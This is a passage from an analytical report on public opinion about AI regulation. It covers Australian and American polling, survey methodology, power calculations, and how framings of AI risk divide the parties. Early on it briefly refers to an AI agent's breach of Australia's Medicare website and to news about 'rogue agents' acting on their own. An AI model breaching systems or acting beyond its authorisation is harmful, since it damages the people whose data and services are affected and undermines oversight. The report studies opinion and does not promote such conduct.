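Public opinion moved much less than the Australian government did. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks people whether AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the share who said they do rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026, before the breach. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), published in November, reports 65% in a later survey. That one-point change is well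 within ordinary sampling error. Xinhua's report gives no interview dates, so some people may have answered before the breach became public. Support for strict rules was also rising before anyone knew of the breach. In February, the Australian foundation Minderoo (2026) found that 69% preferred strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones, up from its previous survey.

American polls show much the same pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of people thought AI did more harm than good in daily life. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Quinnipiac found that 53% thought so, little changed from March.

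Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a bigger shift in emotion, with the share of Americans angry about AI rising from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This could matter for mobilisation, since in Social Change Lab's trial anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. But the surveys are far too widely spaced to attribute the rise to one incident.

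| Question | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 64%, March 2026 | 65%, reported November 2026 |
| United States: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| United States: angry about AI | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

General questions like these could miss a change in salience or in support for a particular rule. The September poll also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most respondents worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the incidents raised those figures. After a summer of news about rogue agents, Quinnipiac's respondents were still more concerned about people using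 AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%).

The Australian case suggests that an incident can lead to regulation without changing the average voter's mind. The public already distrusted AI, and the breach gave Albanese an occasion to act and a company to blame. If incidents usually work this way, earlier messages may matter because they build the agreement a government can later rely on.

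### The same event, several lessons

Australians heard several interpretations of the Medicare breach. Albanese stressed that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Pearlman wrote that it had exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). The Lowy Institute commentary *Hostile acts without intent* raised the question of who controls AI agents. Later, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on officials' emails and texts to reveal delays inside the government too.

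Each of these accounts implies a different remedy. If the problem was late disclosure, the remedy is mandatory reporting. If it was weak defences, the remedy is better government security, which would put no duty on OpenAI. If it was loss of control, the remedy is testing before release. An incident therefore gives campaigners a fact that is hard to deny, but they still have to persuade people that a particular rule would have prevented it. That is a framing problem, and accountability framing seems especially well suited to it when a company has kept quiet. Opponents can offer their own interpretation, and cues from party leaders may decide which one people accept.

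Campaigners also cannot choose when an incident happens, and it would be wrong to hope for a deadly one. They can prepare by having a bill ready, along with an account of the danger that journalists can check quickly. Even then, an incident may come to light during a war or an election and get little attention.

The public also depends on companies to disclose incidents. For about three months the Medicare breach had no effect on Australian opinion, because almost nobody there knew about it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents quickly would give the public more events to judge AI by. If incidents do move opinion, this is a good rule to win first, since it could build support for other rules.

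### Separating the event from its coverage

To measure how an incident changes opinion, researchers need survey answers from before it happened, ideally from the same people they question afterwards. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the 2011 Fukushima disaster and again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, but people's earlier trust in those running the plants strongly predicted their trust afterwards, so the disaster did not erase earlier opinions.

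Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a usable baseline for AI. It reports a survey of 1,320 American adults that ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Researchers would need far fewer people if they questioned the same respondents again instead of finding new ones. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70%, they would need two separate samples of about 1,400 people each, or about 550 people questioned twice if individuals' answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.6.

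A before-and-after difference would still include everything else that happened in between. A comparison country could remove some of it:

effect = (change in Australia) − (change in New Zealand)

If support for mandatory testing rose by seven points in Australia and four in New Zealand, the estimated effect of the Medicare breach would be three points. New Zealanders also read about the breach, so the estimate would probably be too low. It also assumes that, without the breach, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both countries.

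Even this design measures the combined effect of the incident and its coverage. To separate the two, researchers need coverage to vary for reasons unrelated to how serious the incident was. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used the Olympic Games this way and found that the United States was less likely to send relief after a natural disaster if the Olympics or other big stories crowded the disaster out of the news. A similar study of AI would need many incidents, some of which happened to come to light in busy news weeks, along with records of how much coverage each received and what journalists said it meant.

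The quickest test would be an experiment on people who have not yet heard of an incident. One group would read a plain account of it as something that had happened. A second would read nearly the same account as something experts warn could happen, a third would read warnings from company leaders, and a fourth would read nothing. At the end, everyone would be told that the incident was real. The difference between the first two groups would show how much knowing that the event happened affects opinion, which the Engagious tests could not isolate. A repeat survey months later, after most news coverage of the incident had stopped, would show whether any advantage lasts.

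## Does agreement in polls turn into political pressure?

When a government acts on an incident without a visible shift in public opinion, as Australia's did after the Medicare breach, it is relying on support that already existed. People who study the polls disagree about how much that support matters. The AI Policy Institute reads its June 2026 survey as proof that an "AI safety majority" wants binding oversight, regardless of party, age group or question wording. But after the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

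American gun policy shows that broad agreement in polls does not always create enough political pressure to pass a law. In 2013, close to 90% of Americans polled supported background checks on all gun buyers, but the Senate blocked a bill to extend the checks. In 2016, after opponents had campaigned for months, Nevada voters approved wider checks with just over 50% of the vote, while Maine voters rejected them, with 48% in favour.

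AI may already show a gap between public opinion and political action. Only 16% of the institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, yet proposals to do so keep returning in Washington. One reason, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, is that institutions and lobbies largely determine policy on issues that few people rank high. The AI industry is well placed to take advantage of this. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include an OpenAI co-founder, launched in 2025 with about $100 million and supported midterm candidates from both parties.

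### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its founder, Daniel Colson, has argued publicly for regulating advanced AI, so the institute has an interest in finding support for regulation. On 10 and 11 June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, asking about federal oversight in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
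|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
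| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

Most of these questions describe different policies, so the 19-point gap between the highest and lowest levels of support can't simply be attributed to framing. Someone can want safety tests and still doubt that national-security officials should run them. Only the two questions on formal review come close to a comparison of wordings. Support was 68% with the mention of new drugs and 65% without it, but that difference is well within the margin of error, and the question format also changed. The survey therefore gives no real evidence that comparing AI to drugs adds support.

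The question behind the 78% also used a catastrophic framing. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option for no regulation left users responsible for anything illegal. It is unclear how many people would have chosen standards without a reminder of those dangers.

The institute then asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. When the only choice was between that ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Voters apparently object to having no rules much more strongly than they support a ban.

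Local data centres produced the same pattern. Respondents preferred a ban to a data centre under no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the data centre came with safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. The safeguards were a bundle covering security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers, so it's impossible to tell which of them changed people's answers, though it may have been the retraining.

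### Whether other pollsters find the same

An organisation that favours regulation could get large majorities by asking leading questions. But pollsters with no such mission get similar results.

| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Adults | Independent safety standards even if AI slows (support or oppose) | 86% to 9% |
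| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, or too slowly | 64% to 8% |
| Navigator, October | Americans | More regulation, or less | 66% to 12% |
| Pew | Adults | More concerned than excited about AI, or the reverse | 52% to 9% |

The figures come from Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, the Quinnipiac University Poll, Labow, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and, for Pew, TechSpot (2026). The Gallup result described earlier, in which 80% supported safety rules even if they slowed AI development, belongs with them. The institute's own poll found 56% concerned and 18% excited, so its respondents were slightly more likely than Pew's to be concerned and twice as likely to be excited. If the poll were slanted towards alarm, we would expect it to find less excitement than Pew did.

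Almost any competent pollster will find this agreement, but it is harder to determine what people mean by it.

### How the question moves the answer

In the institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Yet only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when mandatory standards were also an option. The proposals differ, since a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people, but that difference hardly explains the 61-point gap.

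Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, a habit called acquiescence. In a 1990s Pew experiment, 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but 33% chose military strength when Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative. The institute's highest figures, between 82% and 86%, all come from agree-or-disagree items. One of these items, with 84% agreement, combined the claims that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A person who accepts the first claim but hasn't thought about the second will probably agree.

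A 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities suggests that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a poll states, explains only part of the agreement. About 2,800 US adults rated statements about AI from −3 to +3. People who agreed that AI poses a significant danger also tended, oddly, to agree with a statement that put ethical problems such as bias above more speculative harms. Rethink Priorities thinks many people are concerned about AI in general. Acquiescence would produce the same result, but it would also make those people more likely to agree that AI development should speed up, and they were less likely to. The survey also randomly varied the wording of a statement of concern about bias and privacy. Agreement averaged 1.4 when the concern appeared on its own and 1.0 when the statement also played down speculative dangers, so the public seems to dislike having to choose between the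 two kinds of risk.

These poll questions did not ask people to weigh trade-offs. The most popular item in the institute's survey, a guaranteed off switch, had 86% support, but the question mentioned no drawback. Researchers use the idea to cover restricting access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model already in use, or cutting the power to a data centre, and a business that runs on the model might feel differently about each. The AP-NORC poll asked people to rate government priorities one at a time, so they could rate all of them highly. About eight in ten considered human control highly important, about half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten people opposed a local data centre in a Gallup poll, which also offered no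 alternative.

Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback, slower AI development, and still found 86% support. But slower development is hardly a drawback to the 64% of adults who think AI is developing too fast. A tougher question would be whether people still want mandatory tests if the AI tools they use at work become more expensive or arrive a year later.

Some people will give opinions on proposals they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Few voters have considered who should review an AI model before release. In Verasight's poll, more than half said they didn't know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic as judges of a model's safety. When such people answer a question about "formal review", their opinions are sincere but new,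 and a good opposing argument could easily change them.

The institute surveyed likely voters, who are older on average than all adults. In its survey, concern about AI rose from 41% among people under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. Moving 10% of the sample from the youngest group to the oldest would raise the overall figure by about three points (0.10 × 32). Likely voters are the right people to survey for a campaign that wants to influence elections, but their answers don't describe the whole public.

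Volunteer panels also attract some careless or fraudulent respondents, who tend to answer positively whatever the question. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, with similar results, although YouGov uses volunteers too and could share the same bias. The weighting makes the survey less precise. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, about the same as for a random sample of 540 people, which is precise enough to establish a majority but not to compare messages.

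### Whether concern about losing control has changed

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60%. They cite a survey that Britain's science department published in 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey of 2025. Two surveys can establish a trend only if similar people were asked the same question, so these two don't show that concern held steady.

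Some people also cite a fall from 67% to 36%, but the survey behind it is hard to trace. Without the original questions, we can't tell whether the two numbers measure the same thing, so the fall is not evidence that opinion changed. A difference that large can come from which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were "very" concerned. Someone who quoted the first figure for one year and the second for another would report a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

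Repeated polls show no sign of a collapse in concern, though their questions are about AI in general. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023 (Pew Research Center, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 2023), and it was 52% again in 2026. Rethink Priorities found that worry rose between 2023 and 2024 and then nearly levelled off. A random adult from its 2025 survey would be more worried than one from its 2023 survey 57% to 59% of the time. There is still no good series of polls on concern about loss of control in particular, which is one example of the shortage of high-quality tracking studies that Dreksler and colleagues complain about.

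### Where AI ranks

In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that addressing AI regulation was extremely or very urgent for the federal government, but they did not have to choose between it and other issues. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share who named advances in computers or technology unprompted never rose above 1% from April to September.

Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI had grown by October, though AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy. The share who wanted more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. This is compatible with Gallup's flat trend, because an issue can rise from fifteenth to sixth among many people's priorities without becoming anyone's first answer. The AI Policy Institute also reports that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but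 people can expect that without caring much about AI themselves.

Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey may help explain the low ranking. On average, people agreed that AI poses a significant danger, but 37% worried only a little about its effects on their lives and society, and 19% did not worry at all. Many people seem to regard AI roughly as they regard asteroids, as a danger they would like somebody to deal with but don't worry about much.

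### The November midterms

The evidence on whether AI affected votes appears contradictory. Buchanan's 1% suggests that it hardly mattered, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten respondents called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

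The polls conflict mostly because they asked different questions. A voter can have a dozen major factors but only one top issue. Neither kind of question shows whether AI changed anyone's vote, because people are poor judges of why they voted as they did. It is more revealing that most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

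Even 1% of voters can matter in a close race. If they would otherwise have split evenly but all backed the same candidate, the margin would move by one point. Buchanan's figure doesn't show whether they leaned one way.

Voters behaved differently when they could vote on the issue by itself. In 41 local contests on data centres and related development, the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that voted for restrictions. These towns don't represent the country, since a local fight had usually put the question on the ballot.

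On the same day, voters gave AI little weight when choosing candidates but rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot. In a race between candidates, someone who cares about AI has to weigh it against taxes, abortion and party loyalty, and may not know which candidate to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A ballot measure removes both problems. If this explanation is right, campaigners could get more political pressure from existing agreement by putting AI rules to a direct vote, or by getting one party to own the issue, than by finding a better message.

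These votes were about buildings, which limits what they show about support for safety regulation. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, warned against treating them as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. He also said the voters he heard from were angry at a world moving out of their control, more than at anything specific AI had done. Buchanan's respondents still put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. This suggests they want regulation, but "crack down" could as easily refer to taxes, layoff rules or electricity prices as to tests for loss of control over AI.

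Politicians may also respond before anyone votes. Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. One lost and the other won, so their results don't show whether the shift was wise. He took the shifts as a sign of public resistance but had not seen either campaign's internal polling. Still, if politicians act on what they expect voters to punish, an issue can put pressure on them even if it barely appears in exit polls.

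### Why agreement is a poor way to rank framings

With 78% already in favour and only 8% opposed, even a very good message has few people left to persuade. Suppose a campaigner wants to know whether a new framing raises support for mandatory standards from 78% to 81%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.78 and p₂ is 0.81. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The bracket comes to 0.1716 + 0.1539, or 0.3255, so:

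n ≈ 7.85 × 0.3255 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,800

That is 2,800 people per message, so a test of six messages would need about 17,000. If the answers needed as much weighting as the institute's did, each group would have to be nearly twice as large. With 300 people per group, the smallest rise a test could reliably detect is about nine points, from 78% to 87%. No framing of AI risk is likely to raise agreement that much, so most message tests that rank framings by agreement are ranking random differences between groups.

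Researchers can make agreement more informative by asking harder questions, such as whether people would accept a specific drawback or still support the rule after hearing the strongest argument against it. Support would start lower and have more room to rise, but the polls would still measure opinion rather than political pressure.

### Counting actions instead

Using a real petition is the cheapest improvement, provided that researchers assign the messages at random and publish the number of signatures for each one, which Social Change Lab has not done. The study would also need fewer people. About 1,800 per group would be enough if 10% signed after one message and 13% after another. That is a 30% increase in signatures, though, and the real differences may well be smaller, which would require larger studies.

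Legislators know that signing a petition takes seconds. Writing to a representative takes more effort, so researchers could give each participant a link to do so and count the messages sent. They should also record what the messages ask for. A text about chatbots and children might produce twice as many messages as one about loss of control, but if none of the messages about chatbots mention testing frontier models, they create pressure for a different law from one that requires such testing.

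Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret. One substitute is to have people choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on AI testing, taxes and abortion vary at random, then estimate how much disagreement on other issues they will tolerate to get AI rules. This clearly identifies people who support testing but won't give up anything for it.

A real ballot measure would be an even better test. Election officials publish results by precinct, so a campaign could randomly assign precincts to receive messages about catastrophic risks, messages about present harms, or no messages, then compare the vote counts. If the measure required independent tests of frontier models before release, and opponents had the money to fight it, the result would show whether 78% support in a poll leads to something closer to 78% of the vote or to the result in Maine.

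## Which framings divide the parties or provoke a backlash?

In November, Democratic and Republican towns alike voted to restrict data centres, but that kind of agreement can fade, as it did on climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. When Gallup asked in the late 1990s whether global warming had begun, Democrats and Republicans differed by only a few percentage points. By 2008 they differed by more than 30. Many people who want AI rules fear that AI will divide the parties in the same way, and some think the wrong message could cause this.

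A message can widen the gap between the parties without lowering support in either. If it raises support for mandatory tests from 80% to 86% among Democrats and from 70% to 71% among Republicans, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If Republican support falls to 65% instead, the message has caused a backlash. A campaigner might accept a wider gap in return for more support overall, at least until the other party takes power, but a backlash is much harder to justify.

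### How the gaps have moved

Few pollsters have kept the same wording in their questions about AI regulation since 2023. Pew has the best repeated questions with results by party, although they measure worry and confidence, not support for rules. The figures below come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

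| View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 to 2025 | 59% → 50% | 46% → 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 to 2026 | 70% → 61% | 54% → 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 to 2026 | 60% → 53% | 59% → 65% |

*Each party includes independents who lean towards it.*

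Republicans became less worried on all three questions, while Democrats became more worried. The biggest change was in confidence in the government, where Republicans went from being the less confident party to the more confident one. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so many people were probably rating the president. The growing gap over companies is a worse sign for campaigners, because the parties used to share a distrust of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in an annual Harris poll, in which the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and very different ones in 2026.

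Support for specific safety rules shows no such split. In a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of each party supported safety mandates, including approval by a government board before release (Transformer, *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*). In the institute's June 2026 survey, 72% of each party supported testing before release (Cawley, 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*). The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough trend.

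A partisan gap appears when pollsters ask about regulation in general. In October, Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Verasight found that 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted "significant regulation". This fits the Engagious dial tests, in which conservatives preferred specific measures to more regulation in general. Campaigners can probably keep more Republican support by describing a specific measure, such as a safety test, than by calling for regulation.

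Agreement can also cross a wider range of parties, as it does in Britain. *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% of the 2,774 British adults surveyed in December 2025 wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Voters leaving Labour were more worried about AI than those staying. They moved in opposite directions, to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act and to the right-wing party Reform UK if they didn't. So voters who share a worry about AI may disagree about who should deal with it.

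### How a new issue becomes partisan

An issue becomes partisan when leaders take sides, voters follow them, and the issue joins a conflict that already divides the parties. Leaders have begun to take sides on AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and concludes that parties are starting to interpret AI's effects on work in very different political terms.

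American voters have been slow to follow. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first. Many of his voters therefore disagree with his priorities without knowing it, or haven't thought about them. Even if their support for safety is sincere, it could fall once they learn his position.

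An experiment published by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope in 2019 shows how that might happen. They told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and told others that he supported the conservative alternative. Either claim was believable because he had spoken on both sides of these issues. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held, even when it was liberal. The Institute for Family Studies may have measured the same effect when it described AI vetting as a White House proposal and found that Trump voters supported it more than Harris voters did.

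Arguments can still persuade people who know their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader took the opposite view. The messages persuaded those participants about as much as they persuaded the others. A good argument for testing AI might therefore still raise support among Republicans after Trump opposed it, but from a lower starting point.

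Experiments on AI framing need to vary the speaker as well as the words. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes one that does both, with messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not loss of control. Brodeur and colleagues also varied the speaker, but they compared only a scientist and a journalist, not party leaders.

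Researchers on cultural cognition study the last step, in which an issue joins an older conflict. Their theory is that people judge a risk partly by what their view of it would imply about the kind of person they are. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most knew little about. Without further information, people who valued free markets and traditional authority held much the same views as people who valued equality and collective action. After reading the same short, balanced text, the first group became more favourable and the second more worried.

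Kahan's team later found that the speaker matters too. Participants read arguments for and against making the HPV vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls, attributed to invented experts whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. Opinion split further when each argument came from the sort of expert people expected to make it, and less when the experts swapped sides. So a conservative calling for AI tests may do more to prevent polarization than any change of wording.

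A larger experiment on AI gives some reason to doubt that information alone will divide people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that was hopeful, gloomy or balanced about automation and AI, and others read nothing. People responded more to the statement that opposed their initial outlook, so opinions moved closer together. But the politician had no party, and the researchers measured the distance between optimists and pessimists, not between left and right.

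### What split state legislatures

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study lawmakers instead of voters. They identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, what tool they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it falls under. Their evidence is a survey of 129 state legislators from around the start of 2022 and the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

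In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, which opponents denied. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry's trade association also spoke for the bill, since the software threatened bail companies' business.

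In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment redefined the problem and also increased the burden on companies, so it's hard to tell which change lost it votes.

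Colorado passed an insurance pricing law on a party-line vote in 2021. Civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, insurers testified against it, and no academics testified. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support. Six academics supported it, and it had few opponents. The second bill was strict, which suggests that strict rules needn't split the parties if the witnesses don't look like one side's usual allies.

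In the survey, similar shares of both parties considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans), but 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Mandatory testing is formal regulation, so agreement about the danger may not extend to support for testing. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on weak rules could be a "pseudo-consensus". Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, and most of the evidence predates ChatGPT, so I would treat the four triggers more as a checklist than as a tested theory.

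### Congress and the campaign money

Most sponsors of AI safety bills in Congress are Democrats. Of the three main proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe, two come from Democrats: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. The bill to ban superintelligence comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat. *Meeting the Coming Wave* mentions that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres.

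Voters also react against the other party's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American climate news and found that Republican scepticism tended to follow statements by prominent Democrats. If the same happens with AI, Sanders could make a ban on superintelligence better known but less popular with Republicans.

Republican politicians have not united behind Trump on AI regulation, though. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from his budget bill. Two months later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government evaluation of advanced AI.

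The campaign money has not followed party lines either. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, and its rival Public First each supported candidates from both parties. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, set up Public First to support AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Donors on both sides apparently think they need allies in both parties, which should slow polarization.

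Voters don't yet see AI as one party's issue. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

### What each framing does by party

**Catastrophic framing** has not divided the parties much so far. In the January 2025 poll, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. The parties differ more over what they would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead. The idea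 that warnings of extinction will come to sound left-wing is only conjecture.

Whether **present-harm framing** divides the parties depends on the harm. State legislators were divided over racial bias but not over privacy. AP-NORC found the parties further apart on environmental harm than on human control, yet majorities of both oppose a data centre near them. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's environmental impact. A message about a town's water may therefore unite people who would disagree over a message about the planet, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

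It is harder to tell whether framing AI risk around jobs divides the parties. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, and these views lined up with party. Protecting children looks like the safest framing because many Republican attorneys general have sued OpenAI, but those lawsuits don't show how voters would respond.

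**Comparative framing** may divide people when it brings a particular agency to mind. In the poll where 74% of each party supported approval by a government board, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans supported authorising the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. Republicans may have objected to that institute more than to agencies in general, since *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts and 33% picked a new agency like the FDA. It is still unknown whether mentioning the FDA widens the party gap.

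The best evidence for **accountability framing** comes from Britain. *UK Compass* found that "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only framing it tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it to a pro-business alternative. In a separate test of five messages, hopeful ones that named nobody responsible split people by party. But preferring one statement to another doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. The result also may not carry over to the United States, where Republicans have grown less suspicious of AI companies and some of the best-known technology billionaires are Trump's allies.

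The usual suggestion for reaching Republicans is to present the rules as security against hostile countries. This fits the finding that conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the message stressed patriotism. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), voters in states with competitive Senate races favoured keeping AI out of enemies' hands by about four to one.

But export controls would satisfy that wish without anyone testing a model at home. Security wording also reminds people of the race with China, which is the main framing used against regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when it might mean America losing its lead. Support for an international agreement would be harder to win. In a Fox News (2026) poll, six in ten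 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

The proposed remedy can change whether people believe in the danger. In an experiment that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming when they read about free-market solutions, but only 22% did when they read about government regulation. An AI message that opens by proposing a new federal agency could make some Republicans doubt the risk.

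### Do messages push opinion backwards?

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. They may get angry, think of counterarguments, or want the forbidden thing more. Telling people they must stop using chatbots could provoke reactance. A message about testing by developers seems less likely to, because it doesn't restrict readers' own choices, although some conservatives might see any new regulation as a threat to freedom.

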